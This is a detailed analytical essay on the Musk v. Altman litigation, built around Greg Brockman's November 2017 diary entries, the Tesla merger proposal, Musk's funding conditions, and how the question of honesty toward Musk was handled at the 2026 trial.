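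She also described the sequence of events that Musk's argument depends on. In September, before the breakfast, Altman told Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman sent word through Zilis that he would "like to continue with" it. Musk argued that the two men were reassuring him while they "secretly planned" a for-profit company, according to the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces.

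In September, Brockman told Musk what he would like, which is less than a promise, and seven weeks later he wrote that he truly wanted the b-corp instead. The November note is hard to reconcile with his message to Musk, but it cannot prove what he intended in September. He might have meant what he said and then gone back to his earlier preference when the money did not appear.

In another entry, written a few days after the breakfast and headed "our plan", Brockman wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". The heading helps Musk, while the "maybe" helps OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers date the decision to create a for-profit subsidiary to 2018. By March of that year, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman was telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI training hardware. So the founders went from a wish to something like a plan within about four months, but the published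 documents do not show when they made up their minds.

### The options Brockman ranked

OpenAI replied that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a b-corp but were open to staying with the non-profit if it could raise enough money. Sutskever's remark about being happy in the non-profit world supports this less than it seems to, because he made it before the breakfast where he and Brockman concluded that they "truly" wanted the b-corp.

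Two later passages are better evidence. In one, Brockman wrote that they "would have preferred the b-corp" but "prefer the non-profit to tesla". In the other, he ranked three ways forward:

1. "b-corp w/ appropriate control structure"
2. "non-profit w/ lots of funding"
3. "us quitting and doing our own thing"

OpenAI's commentary quotes both passages without the surrounding text, so readers cannot check what led up to them. Still, the list makes it hard to argue that the founders had settled on a for-profit company. Brockman's second choice was a well-funded non-profit, and he had some reason to think it possible. According to an email that The Verge lists among the exhibits, Altman had told Zilis in September that Holden Karnofsky, a leader in the effective altruism movement, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

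In his email of 20 September, Musk had told his co-founders to "go do something on your own" or continue with the non-profit. Brockman's ranking included both options, as quitting to start something new and as a well-funded non-profit. Only his favourite, the b-corp, fell outside what Musk had offered. The co-founders could pursue it openly by persuading Musk to change his mind, or try to do it without him.

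### The proposal to join Tesla

OpenAI says Musk spent the autumn of 2017 trying to convince his co-founders that merging into Tesla was the only way to achieve their mission. If so, Brockman was choosing between a b-corp and absorption into Tesla, and the breakfast conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp" may mainly reflect his wish to stay independent.

The written proposal that has become public is from early 2018. Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla the previous June, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not grow large enough to compete seriously with Google. He thought a for-profit OpenAI might attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would distract from research. He considered it more promising for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which became the proposal's best-known phrase. OpenAI's researchers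 would help Tesla finish a self-driving car, which he thought possible in two or three years, and the sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, said Karpathy was right, and called Tesla the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google".

Gonzalez Rogers mentioned the "cash cow" proposal in her account of the 2017 talks, but later in the same ruling she dated the exhibit to February 2018. Her account is therefore not separate evidence that Musk was pressing for a merger in November.

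Other evidence also suggests that Musk wanted to merge OpenAI with Tesla. Brockman's comparison of the non-profit with Tesla makes little sense unless somebody had suggested that OpenAI join Tesla. Zilis, who had worked for Musk and had no obvious reason to help OpenAI, testified that he wanted to make OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and that the other three refused, as Techzine reported. She also said that offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors in his opening statement that Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI and merge it with Tesla (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Zilis's testimony supports at least the claim about the merger.

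The founders objected to Tesla partly because of its purpose. In their "Honest Thoughts" email of September, Brockman and Sutskever had already worried that Musk would buy Cerebras, a chip start-up, through Tesla. They pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. OpenAI says that Musk's Tesla proposal would have given it a billion-dollar budget right away, more than seven times what it received in donations from 2016 to 2020. Turning that down is some evidence that Brockman and Sutskever cared about more than funding.

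### What Musk knew

OpenAI says the preference for a b-corp "was not a secret" and that the founders shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff. This is plainly right for early September. On the September call with Brockman and Sutskever, Musk asked how OpenAI could become a b-corp and said that working this out would be his top priority. He said he had never heard of a b-corp until Altman brought it up. Sutskever mentioned keeping the non-profit and adding an ordinary company, but he preferred a new company "beholden to the mission". Musk agreed that the new company sounded better and promised to work out the details of "the whole B-corp thing" the next day.

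Birchall registered a benefit corporation for Musk on 15 September. In a text to Zilis and others about creating it, Musk wrote "as I promised Greg and Ilya". The Verge's list calls the registration document the certificate of OpenAI, Inc., but that company name belongs to the non-profit. The founders never agreed on terms for using the new company.

Musk's lawyers quoted the call notes selectively, but OpenAI has also overstated what they show. It claims that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a non-profit controls a benefit corporation and owns part of it. Musk said only that the non-profit should survive in some form, not whether it would control anything. OpenAI also credits Sutskever, not Musk, with suggesting that the company have a connection to the mission. But Musk had called for something philanthropic before Sutskever gave his view.

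The evidence for October is much thinner. By OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever early that month what Musk wanted from them before he would support the non-profit again. They asked whether a b-corp with Musk was still possible. She replied that Musk had told her it could be, but not for the next six to nine months, which would let tempers cool and give him time to increase Tesla Model 3 production. A few weeks later, OpenAI says, Musk called it a "happy accident" that the for-profit had not happened, because it could never have raised enough money.

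If Musk did leave open the possibility of a b-corp in 2018, Brockman's preference in November looks far less like a betrayal. But OpenAI prints no message from Zilis or Musk to support this, although it had published Brockman's texts with Zilis from July and September. Zilis's trial testimony helps OpenAI a little. She said the other three accepted the non-profit but "did not abandon interest" in a for-profit company, in the words of Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She also said she often passed on what the founders told her during the August and September talks. The report does not record her saying that she told Musk in October or November that they still wanted a b-corp.

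Brockman's November entry also covers a meeting with Musk, at which Brockman and Sutskever presented ways to raise more donations. Brockman recorded that they told Musk they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". This was consistent with the second option on his list, and he may have meant it. But the published text doesn't show that they told Musk it was their second choice, and Brockman expected that Musk could fairly accuse them of dishonesty about still wanting a for-profit.

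### A for-profit with Musk and one without him

OpenAI often responds to the November entry with evidence from September, when Musk also wanted a for-profit. That evidence damages Musk's claim that he gave money on the condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit, but it does much less to rebut the claim that Altman and Brockman deceived him.

In September Musk was helping to design the for-profit company. He would have owned about half of it and had the largest say in running it, so his co-founders could hardly have hidden from him that they wanted to move beyond the non-profit. But his agreement depended on having that power. In August, when Zilis and Birchall were discussing the paperwork for a for-profit, Zilis wrote that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely". Accepting a for-profit on those terms did not amount to agreeing to one in which he had no shares and no vote.

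By November Musk had withdrawn his proposal, stopped his quarterly gifts and heard from both Altman and Brockman that they were willing to continue with the non-profit. He had given OpenAI about $31.4 million by then, according to figures Birchall sent Zilis in August. If his co-founders wanted to turn OpenAI into a company without him, he had an interest in knowing, because it affected whether he should keep paying its rent and lending it his name.

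The breakfast sentence does not show whether they wanted Musk in or out. He could have been a minority shareholder in a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure", and Altman had just said he would prefer to keep him involved. Musk's lawyers needed other lines from the entry, in which Brockman wrote that they wanted Musk out, to argue that the preference for a b-corp was a reason for concealment.

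OpenAI's defence has a gap at the same point. OpenAI describes an October conversation about a b-corp that would include Musk, but does not say that anyone told him his co-founders might want one without him. It says that in early November they "privately considered removing Elon from our board".

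## The worry that a promise to stay non-profit would be a lie

Later in the November entry, Brockman considered what he and Sutskever could tell Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that he didn't want to say it either: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

The passage is good evidence that Brockman was not committed to the non-profit on 6 November 2017. When someone makes an honest commitment and changes their mind three months later, people don't normally call the original commitment a lie. Brockman did, presumably because he already wanted the b-corp and thought it might happen soon. The two sides disagree about what he did, knowing that he was not committed.

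In the text that OpenAI published, Brockman next drafted something else to tell Musk. The "statement must be", he wrote, that they had concerns right now and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". He hypothesized that they would be in a "totally diff world" after two research projects, "robot hand and 5v5". According to emails that OpenAI released in 2024, Sutskever had told Musk in June that within six months OpenAI's robotic hand would manage at least one of three feats, such as solving a Rubik's cube single-handed. "5v5" was the full five-a-side version of Dota 2. Brockman seems to have hoped that success in both would make donors more generous.

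Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and thought that more money would not make them move faster just then. The $150 million was about four and a half times what OpenAI took in during 2017, so he had good reason to doubt that donors would cover it. But if extra money wouldn't have sped up the work, he also had no urgent need for a b-corp.

Musk's lawyers quoted the lines about a lie in their brief as evidence that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk", but they left out the draft statement. Judge Gonzalez Rogers also left it out when she quoted the passage in her January 2026 ruling. The draft weakens the brief's description, because it shows that Brockman was planning to tell Musk that he and Sutskever had doubts about the non-profit. It doesn't clear him entirely, since it doesn't mention that the two had just concluded they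 wanted a b-corp.

### Musk's conditions for paying again

OpenAI says Brockman was thinking about a specific request. In his email of 20 September, Musk had refused to fund OpenAI until his co-founders made "a firm commitment to stay". According to The Verge's list of exhibits, Zilis told Musk later that month that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to give "a guarantee that they won't go off doing something else".

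By OpenAI's account, Zilis told the two men in early October that Musk wanted two more seats on the non-profit's board. He also wanted them to agree not to quit for some time and to sign a non-solicit, a contract term that bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. Piedmont Exedra reported that Brockman testified at trial that the period was two years and the terms also applied to Altman.

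As OpenAI and Brockman describe them, none of these terms mentions OpenAI's legal form. The founders could have accepted all three and later proposed a for-profit company, although Musk would have had more votes to oppose it. But OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever understood that they were being asked to commit to the non-profit, and thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit without Musk's approval. This fits the wording of the passage, in which a later b-corp would make the commitment a lie.

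The terms also restricted only one side. Brockman and Sutskever worried that Musk could start a competitor "without consequence" while they were stuck in an organisation that couldn't raise enough money. Musk was already competing with OpenAI for staff. He had hired Karpathy for Tesla in June, and in October he told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of his company Neuralink, to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI". That same month, he was apparently asking his OpenAI co-founders not to recruit its staff if they left.

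They had fairly little to gain by agreeing. If Musk had resumed giving $5 million a quarter, he would have covered about 13% of the $150 million that Brockman thought OpenAI might need in 2018. He might have given more once he was satisfied, but no published document contains such an offer.

OpenAI says they considered the terms and never accepted them. OpenAI is a defendant, and it has not published any message from October that sets out the terms. Still, there are reasons to believe its account. Zilis's September report confirms that Musk wanted some kind of guarantee. Just before the disputed passage, Brockman wrote an unfinished thought about what would happen "if he starts the competitor", and he returned to that worry a few lines later. Musk also never resumed his quarterly gifts, as one would expect if nobody had met his conditions.

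### A confession or a refusal

Musk reads the diary as showing that Brockman knew he and Altman had misled their donor. They had told Musk in September that they were happy with the non-profit, but by November Brockman thought it would be a lie to say they were committed to it. Bloomberg Law reported that Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, called their assurances "knowingly false".

OpenAI reads the same words as a refusal to lie. In its account, Brockman could have got Musk to resume funding by saying he was committed to staying non-profit, but decided he couldn't honestly say it. "No one ever lied to Elon," the company wrote in January 2026, adding that nobody had falsely told him they had accepted his terms.

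The grammar favours OpenAI. "Cannot say", "don't wanna say" and "statement must be" all refer to a conversation Brockman had not yet had. If he had thought he had already lied to Musk, he would more naturally have written that they shouldn't have said it. He describes a meeting with Musk later in the entry, so he was probably preparing for that meeting.

But OpenAI has answered a narrower accusation than the one Musk made. His fraud claim, as he pleaded it, concerned messages from September, before Zilis had passed on the October conditions, and it did not depend on anyone accepting those conditions. If the September messages misled Musk, Brockman's refusal to go further in November would not have corrected them. Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could show an intent to deceive, and she left the question to a jury.

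### What Altman and Brockman had told Musk

The published record contains five statements that Musk could have taken as assurances. FindLaw's copy of the January ruling has the wording of all five.

| Date | Speaker and channel | Statement | Before or after the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2017 | Altman, in an email to Musk | "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" | Before |
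| Late September 2017 | Brockman, as reported by Zilis | He would "like to continue with the non-profit structure" | Before |
| Late September 2017 | Altman, as reported by Zilis | "[g]reat with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it" | Before |
| November 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, at a meeting with Musk | They wanted "more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there" | Probably just after |
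| January 2018 | Brockman, in a written message to Musk | OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit" | After |

In none of the quoted statements do the two men say they were committed to the non-profit, which Brockman refused to say. Altman said he was enthusiastic, Brockman said what he would like or wanted, and in January Brockman offered to make an effort. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless summarised the September messages as the two men reaffirming "their commitment" to the non-profit. Her reading is reasonable, because Musk had just told them to leave or continue with the non-profit, and they replied that they were glad to continue, which a donor could easily take as a commitment.

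Sources disagree about who wrote the September message attributed to Brockman. In the ruling, Gonzalez Rogers describes an email from Brockman to Zilis. OpenAI's motion for summary judgment calls it a "second-hand report to Musk, filtered through Shivon Zilis", and The Verge and Bloomberg Law describe an email from Zilis to Musk. Zilis probably wrote it, since these three descriptions agree and the wording reported by The Verge refers to Brockman and Sutskever in the third person. If so, Musk read Zilis's summary, and Brockman may have expressed himself more strongly or more weakly.

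Zilis also told Musk that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in Brockman and Sutskever during the negotiations. According to The Verge, Altman planned to spend ten days away from OpenAI to think about how much he wanted to work with them. This makes it less likely that Altman and Brockman were coordinating a deception that week. They could still have misled Musk separately, but then Brockman's private notes would be poor evidence of what Altman was thinking.

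OpenAI's lawyers argued that the September statements were "at best, expressions of present feeling", which cannot be false in the way that a statement of fact can. They cited *Clay v. Koch*, in which the same federal court held in 1996 that a defendant's claim to be "committed" to a company was too vague to support a finding of fraud. By that standard, Brockman might have escaped liability even if he had used the word "committed", though he evidently took the word more seriously than his lawyers did eight years later. Earlier in the case, Gonzalez Rogers had called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified legally binding promises.

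The January statement is potentially the most damaging of the five, because Brockman made it after writing the disputed passage. In November he thought he could not claim to be committed to the non-profit. About three months later he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain one, explaining that its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". The promise is weak because "try" leaves room for failure, but it is honest only if he meant to try. OpenAI's own account raises doubts about that. The company wrote in 2026 that by the end of its November talks with Musk "it was clear" it would need a long-term solution other than "remaining solely a non-profit indefinitely".

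OpenAI can reply that the word "solely" makes the two statements compatible. An organisation can remain a non-profit and own a for-profit subsidiary, as OpenAI has done since 2019. Whether Musk would have understood Brockman that way depends partly on what the founders had told him earlier in January, when they were discussing such a subsidiary.

### Three months later

OpenAI had not become a b-corp by 6 February 2018, three months after the November entry. On a literal reading, a promise made in November would therefore have passed Brockman's own test, but only narrowly.

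During the winter the founders worked on an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation raises money by selling new digital tokens to the public. They hoped to raise $10 billion, also Sutskever's upper estimate of the hardware cost of AGI. OpenAI says the ICO would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. So about ten weeks after Brockman worried about "doing b-corp", he and his colleagues were planning to add some kind of for-profit company.

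OpenAI says that Musk supported the plan, and that in mid-January he congratulated them on a successful fundraising effort, agreed that they should do the ICO and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. If this is accurate, it is strong evidence against the idea that they were hiding a for-profit from him that month. But OpenAI has quoted no message from Musk to support this account, and it does not say whether anyone told him that the ICO required a for-profit subsidiary.

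By the end of January, Musk opposed the ICO. "I have considered the ICO approach and will not support it," he wrote in an email that The Verge lists among the exhibits. He predicted a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved and called the plan an "unwise diversion". The email shows that he knew about the ICO. It reads more like a first decision on a proposal than the withdrawal of an earlier agreement, although he could have agreed hastily and then changed his mind. OpenAI says the others had also lost enthusiasm for the idea by then.

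In the quoted parts of the email, Musk complained about OpenAI's credibility, its weak board and the way it had been managed. He added that unless they fixed things, his engagement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association with OpenAI. He did not object that the ICO would break a promise to remain a non-profit, which is some evidence that he wasn't treating the non-profit form as a settled condition of his support. The evidence is weaker if nobody had told him about the subsidiary.

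Brockman's statement about trying to remain a non-profit is part of this correspondence. Gonzalez Rogers cites the same exhibit for that statement and for Altman's work on "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering". OpenAI says they told Musk about this structure and that they would be "curious to hear your feedback". So at about the same time, Musk seems to have been reassured about the non-profit and told that the founders were designing a new way to raise money. The published wording does not show whether the new structure included a for-profit company.

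On a video call in February, Musk told the other founders that he was leaving the board. Zilis wrote to him, probably soon afterwards, that Sutskever had been "visibly devastated". She asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing, or start to distance herself. Musk told her to stay close, but said that they would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He saw "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla.

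Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations after Musk withheld his funding, according to an earlier post by OpenAI. The founders therefore did not need to make Musk a false promise to pay their staff, which makes a deliberate lie for money somewhat less likely. But Musk was still paying for their offices, and they had reasons to avoid a public quarrel with him.

OpenAI decided to create its for-profit subsidiary later in 2018 and announced it in March 2019, sixteen months after Brockman wrote the passage. Sixteen months looks better than the three he mentioned, but he gave three months as an example of a reversal that would expose the promise as a lie. Whether he expected the reversal when he spoke matters more than how long it took.

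### Brockman's denial at trial

On 4 May 2026, Molo read the passage to Brockman in front of the jury. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, Molo used it to argue that Brockman had feared it would look bad if the founders "continued to say" they were committed to the non-profit while planning to convert it. The word "continued" implies that they had already been saying this, which was the point in dispute.

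Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit, according to Yuan (2026) in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. The next day, OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether he had ever promised Musk that OpenAI would not create a for-profit subsidiary, and he said no. In Piedmont Exedra's report, she then asked whether he had told Musk that OpenAI would always remain a "for-profit", and he again said no. Either Eddy or the reporter almost certainly meant "non-profit", since the question makes no sense otherwise.

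The published messages support these limited denials. None contains a promise never to create a subsidiary, and Musk probably wouldn't have asked for a commitment in October if he thought he already had one. But Brockman testified that after Musk's ultimatum they said they would accept the existing non-profit arrangement. That is stronger than saying they would "like to continue" with it, and closer to what Musk says he understood. Eddy asked about explicit promises, so Brockman didn't have to explain whether he had let Musk believe the matter was settled when, by Brockman's own private account in November, it wasn't.

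## The line "we weren't honest with him"

Brockman's worry about lying to Musk led him to write, more bluntly, that "the true answer is that we want him out". The line appears in the text of the November entry that OpenAI published, after he admitted that he was "not feeling so great about all of this". Earlier, he had drafted a statement for Musk about their "concerns" and considered what might happen if Musk started a competitor. He wrote that they were "really unsure" it would end in a good place, and that they had a "great position of power" for now, but it could "all go away very quickly".

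The words "true answer" are awkward for OpenAI because Brockman had just drafted what to tell Musk. The draft mentioned doubts and fundraising but not any wish for Musk to leave, and he seems to have noticed that he had left out the main thing.

Brockman then recalled a conversation with Zilis, who had asked how they were going to raise "the billions" in the non-profit. So Musk's own liaison was questioning whether donations would be enough. The next remark, which could be Zilis's view or Brockman's, is that Musk would of course not risk his personal money or give up on Mars. Brockman asked why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything".

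Brockman then wrote that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight". He was thinking about the office, he added, "and we're in the office". He may have been picturing a quarrel with Musk while OpenAI worked in a space that Musk paid for and Neuralink shared. He expected Musk to tell a story, which "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The dishonesty he had in mind was about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him".

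### Why they wanted Musk out

Brockman expected a nasty fight partly because he had already had one with Musk. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* recounts his testimony about a meeting in late August 2017, at which Musk learned that the others would not give him control of the planned company. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a present for Musk. According to Brockman, Musk got angry, sat thinking for several minutes and said, "I decline." He then stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Instead Musk grabbed the painting, started to leave, then turned and asked, "When will you be departing OpenAI?" At trial, Molo mocked Brockman's account as a complaint that Musk had been "mean" to Brockman.

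OpenAI also says that during the talks, Musk asked the founders to check references with people who had worked closely with him, and one of these people warned them that he tends to vilify those who quit his companies. So when Brockman wrote about Musk's "story", he probably expected Musk to tell it widely. But he can't have been thinking only of a smear, because he wrote that the story would be correct.

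The other reason was control. By OpenAI's account, Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past. When the founders discussed who would succeed him, it says, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI says his departure would have ended this impasse and made it easier to find a structure for raising capital. The wish to remove Musk was therefore closely connected to the wish for a for-profit company.

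Brockman most likely used "out" to mean off the board. He testified that he and Sutskever discussed removing Musk from it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it privately considered doing so. They decided against it. OpenAI says they thought it was right to keep looking for a way forward with Musk, and quotes another part of the November entry, where Brockman recorded Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". Sutskever thought they should try to make the non-profit work and convince Musk to stay.

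Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Musk's lawyers asked Brockman in his deposition about Sutskever's concerns, so OpenAI did not invent the objection for its public reply. The objection makes it less clear whom Brockman meant by "we" when he wrote that "we want him out". Altman had said he would prefer to keep Musk involved, and Sutskever had moral doubts about forcing him out. This leaves Brockman as the founder who most clearly wanted Musk gone, although Sutskever could have wanted that too and still thought it wrong to force him out.

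They probably had reasons besides conscience for keeping Musk on the board. He was paying for their office, and they were afraid that he would build a competitor inside Tesla, which a vote to remove him would have made more likely. Keeping him also doesn't settle whether they were honest with him, because he could have stayed on the board for months without knowing that they had discussed removing him.

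### What Musk could "correctly" say

At trial, Molo argued that reflections in the notes showed Brockman knew a for-profit subsidiary would break the assurances to Musk and make Brockman and Altman "liars", the word Local News Matters used in its report. The published part of the November entry does not contain that word, and Brockman's sentence about honesty is harder to interpret than Molo suggested.

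The future tense helps OpenAI. Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will" be correct, just after mentioning the fight that would prompt it, over turning OpenAI into a for-profit. He can be read as predicting what Musk could truthfully say if they converted it. They had not done so, and someone who sees that a step would put him in the wrong may well decide not to take it.

But Musk would be complaining that they had hidden what they wanted, and they already wanted it. "Still wanting" describes what Brockman wanted on 6 November, the day he and Sutskever concluded that they "truly" wanted the b-corp. They could be dishonest about that without ever creating a company, and a conversion would only reveal it. The word "correctly" also helps Musk, because with it Brockman concedes that Musk would be right to accuse them of dishonesty.

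It is less clear when Brockman thought the dishonesty happened, or would happen. He was imagining a future fight, so the past tense in "weren't honest" could refer to the messages they had sent Musk in September, a meeting with him later that day, or something they had not yet said. "In the end" makes it unlikely that he meant the summer negotiations, since Musk was then helping to design a for-profit himself. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) described Brockman's musings as open to several interpretations, "some perhaps innocuous".

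The sentence is hard to read as wholly innocent, though I would not call it a confession to a lie already told. Brockman seems to have thought that if they went on as they were, Musk would end up with a fair grievance. He would have had no reason to expect one if he believed they had already told Musk what they wanted.

Musk's lawyers cut the words "just without him" from their brief, which is strange because those words contain the most hurtful part of the sentence, that his co-founders wanted the company but not him. The lawyers may have wanted a shorter quotation, but the full wording is also a problem for Musk. Together, "still" and "just without him" imply that there had been a plan for a for-profit that included him, which doesn't fit well with his claim that he gave money on condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit.

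### The meeting with Musk

In OpenAI's text of the entry, Brockman's notes on the meeting with Musk come after these lines, so if he typed the entry in order, he wrote all of them before he saw Musk that day. Fortune gives the opposite order: Brockman and Altman assure Musk at a meeting that OpenAI will stay a non-profit, and Brockman then writes that he can't say they are committed to it. The January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, dates the meeting to 6 November and describes Brockman and Sutskever, not Altman, presenting ideas to Musk.

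Brockman wrote the entry before the meeting, so he did not give Musk an assurance that day and then go home and write the opposite. But he did go into the meeting having just written down what it would be dishonest to conceal.

Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the non-profit and raise money there. OpenAI says they also told him they would eventually need $10 billion, which seemed totally impossible to him. Brockman recorded Musk's reasons. Musk had worked hard on Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office". Dustin, presumably the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had donated but not shown up in person. Others were named on OpenAI's website but had given nothing. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure.

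Musk also said he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and had thought he would be "one piece". His share of all donations from 2016 to 2020 was about 29%, but both figures can be right. If the $31.4 million that Birchall counted in August 2017 was 70% of the cash, donors had given about $45 million in total by then, and other people gave much more over the next three years. On that estimate, Brockman and Sutskever were proposing to raise more than 200 times what OpenAI had collected in its first two years. Musk's complaint about unpaid pledges could also have applied to Brockman, who never gave the $100,000 he had promised.

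Yet Musk was "super supportive of us trying", Brockman wrote. Musk said he would be happy with any donor, even people who only wanted access to him, and would give them fancy titles and diminish his own. If the two of them succeeded, he wanted to learn from them. He also boasted that he could raise what appears to be $1 billion for Tesla in a week, and asked whether they had seen Tesla's financials.

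Brockman wrote that it was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone", because they now had a goal. He thought reaching it would show Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at", and if they failed, they would "deal with it then".

These remarks are good evidence that Brockman meant to try. He had no reason to fake enthusiasm in notes he didn't expect anyone to read, and he obviously liked the idea of beating Musk at fundraising. The plan also followed Sutskever's advice to try to make the non-profit work. So what they told Musk about raising donations was probably true.

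It was also incomplete. The published notes don't show Brockman and Sutskever telling Musk that they had just decided they truly wanted the b-corp, or that they had thought about removing him. They may have told him more than the published extracts show, because OpenAI's text has a cut just before Musk's reply, where Brockman probably described what he and Sutskever had said. But OpenAI had the whole entry and good reason to print any line in which they told Musk about the b-corp, so most likely there isn't one.

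Leaving something out can be fraud under California law. The ruling lists concealment and nondisclosure, along with false statements, as forms of misrepresentation. Silence alone is not usually enough, but a person who chooses to tell part of the story may have a duty to tell the rest if the part alone would mislead. Musk could argue that Brockman and Sutskever told only part of the story when they presented the fundraising plan without mentioning what they would rather do.

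OpenAI's best answer is that Musk did not believe in the plan. He thought donors would never provide $10 billion, so he had good reason to expect that OpenAI would soon need another source of money, and he had spent the late summer negotiating for one. This makes it harder for him to say that the meeting led him to expect OpenAI to stay a non-profit permanently. But Musk could doubt the plan without knowing that the people presenting it would prefer another one that excluded him. He was offering to court donors and give up part of his title for the sake of the non-profit, and he might have offered less if he had known that Brockman wanted him out.

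### The entry six days later

Despite his enthusiasm for the fundraising plan, Brockman was soon considering the alternative again. The ruling places his entry headed "our plan" only "days later". AIChief's *His story will correctly be that we weren’t honest with him*, a repost of The Verge's live report from the trial, puts it six days after Brockman told Musk that they wanted to raise money in the non-profit. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* gives the same interval, although it confuses this entry with the question about $1 billion. Counting from the meeting on 6 November, he wrote it on about 12 November 2017.

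"We've been thinking that maybe we should just flip to a for profit," Brockman wrote, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper that quoted court filings. He continued, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." AIChief quotes the second sentence with "making money" instead of "making the money". The judge quoted the first sentence without "just" and omitted the second, quoting instead Brockman's remark about "making the billions" from the same entry.

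"Just flip" sounds impatient, as if Brockman were tired of looking for donors. People tend to say that something "sounds great and all" before explaining what is wrong with it. The published quotations stop there, so he may have gone on to raise an objection.

"Us" is ambiguous too. It could mean OpenAI, which needed billions for computers, or the founders. Brockman had asked in September what would take him to $1 billion, so he was probably thinking at least partly of himself.

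On 4 May 2026, Molo asked Brockman about the entry. "It was expression of a frustration, not a plan," Brockman replied. Molo asked whether he had rehearsed that answer, and he said no.

The heading "our plan" counts against Brockman, though it may also have covered the fundraising he and Sutskever had just proposed. So he could be right that the founders had no settled plan for a for-profit on 12 November. But frustration is not a full explanation. "We've been thinking" suggests that he had discussed the idea with somebody and that they had been considering it for a while. It would also be surprising if six days of fundraising had worn him out, since he had at first called the meeting the best possible result.

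A simpler explanation is that he had wanted the for-profit all along, though he was willing to try the non-profit first and perhaps hoped it would work. This fits what he had written on 6 November about "still wanting" it. It also makes the omission at the meeting more serious, because he and Sutskever apparently kept a lasting preference from Musk.

### Whether they were "absolutely honest"

Brockman nevertheless testified, "We were absolutely honest with Elon." If he meant that they never told Musk anything false, the published notes on the November meeting do not contradict him. But in private he had used a stricter standard than avoiding false statements. When he wrote that Musk could correctly say they "weren't honest", he was thinking of what they still wanted.

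He has a better argument if "in the end" refers to when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. According to the ruling, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for it on 31 August 2018, and Musk did not respond. Altman also sent him a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, a few days before OpenAI made it. Musk's co-founders did create a for-profit without him, as Brockman had imagined, but they did not wait until it was done to tell him.

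However, Musk was still a director in November 2017 and could have tried to stop them or bargained for a place in the new company. By the time he received the term sheet nine months later, he had resigned from the board and no longer had that chance.

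## The remark that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit"

Brockman ended his notes on the meeting of 6 November 2017 looking forward to outdoing Musk at fundraising. In the text that OpenAI published, he then added "another realization from this", that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". He explained that stealing meant "to convert to a b-corp without him". He wrote that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that Musk was "really not an idiot".

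The words "from this" tie the remark to the meeting. Musk had apparently told Brockman and Sutskever that "one of the two of us is not based in reality", but he had also backed their attempt to find donors. Earlier in the same entry, Brockman had written that they wanted Musk out. He seems to have felt worse about that after Musk was so supportive.

Brockman's comment that Musk was not an idiot could mean that Musk would notice what they were doing and fight it, which fits Brockman's earlier prediction of "a very nasty fight". It could also mean that Brockman now respected Musk's judgement more. On the first reading, Brockman was partly worried about getting caught. But he put the moral objection first, and he didn't need to call the plan morally bankrupt if he only thought it was risky.

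Musk's lawyers quoted the remark in their brief opposing summary judgment, but left out the comment about Musk's intelligence and the words linking the remark to the meeting. They put it right after the lines about a lie and about not being honest, as further evidence of concealment. In the entry, a long account of the meeting separates the remark from those lines, and Brockman was writing about taking something from Musk, not about hiding it.

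### Musk's slogan

Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026) reports that Musk told jurors on 28 April 2026, "It is not okay to steal a charity, that's my view." According to his side, Brockman admitted in his remark that converting OpenAI without Musk would be wrong, and he and Altman later did it anyway.

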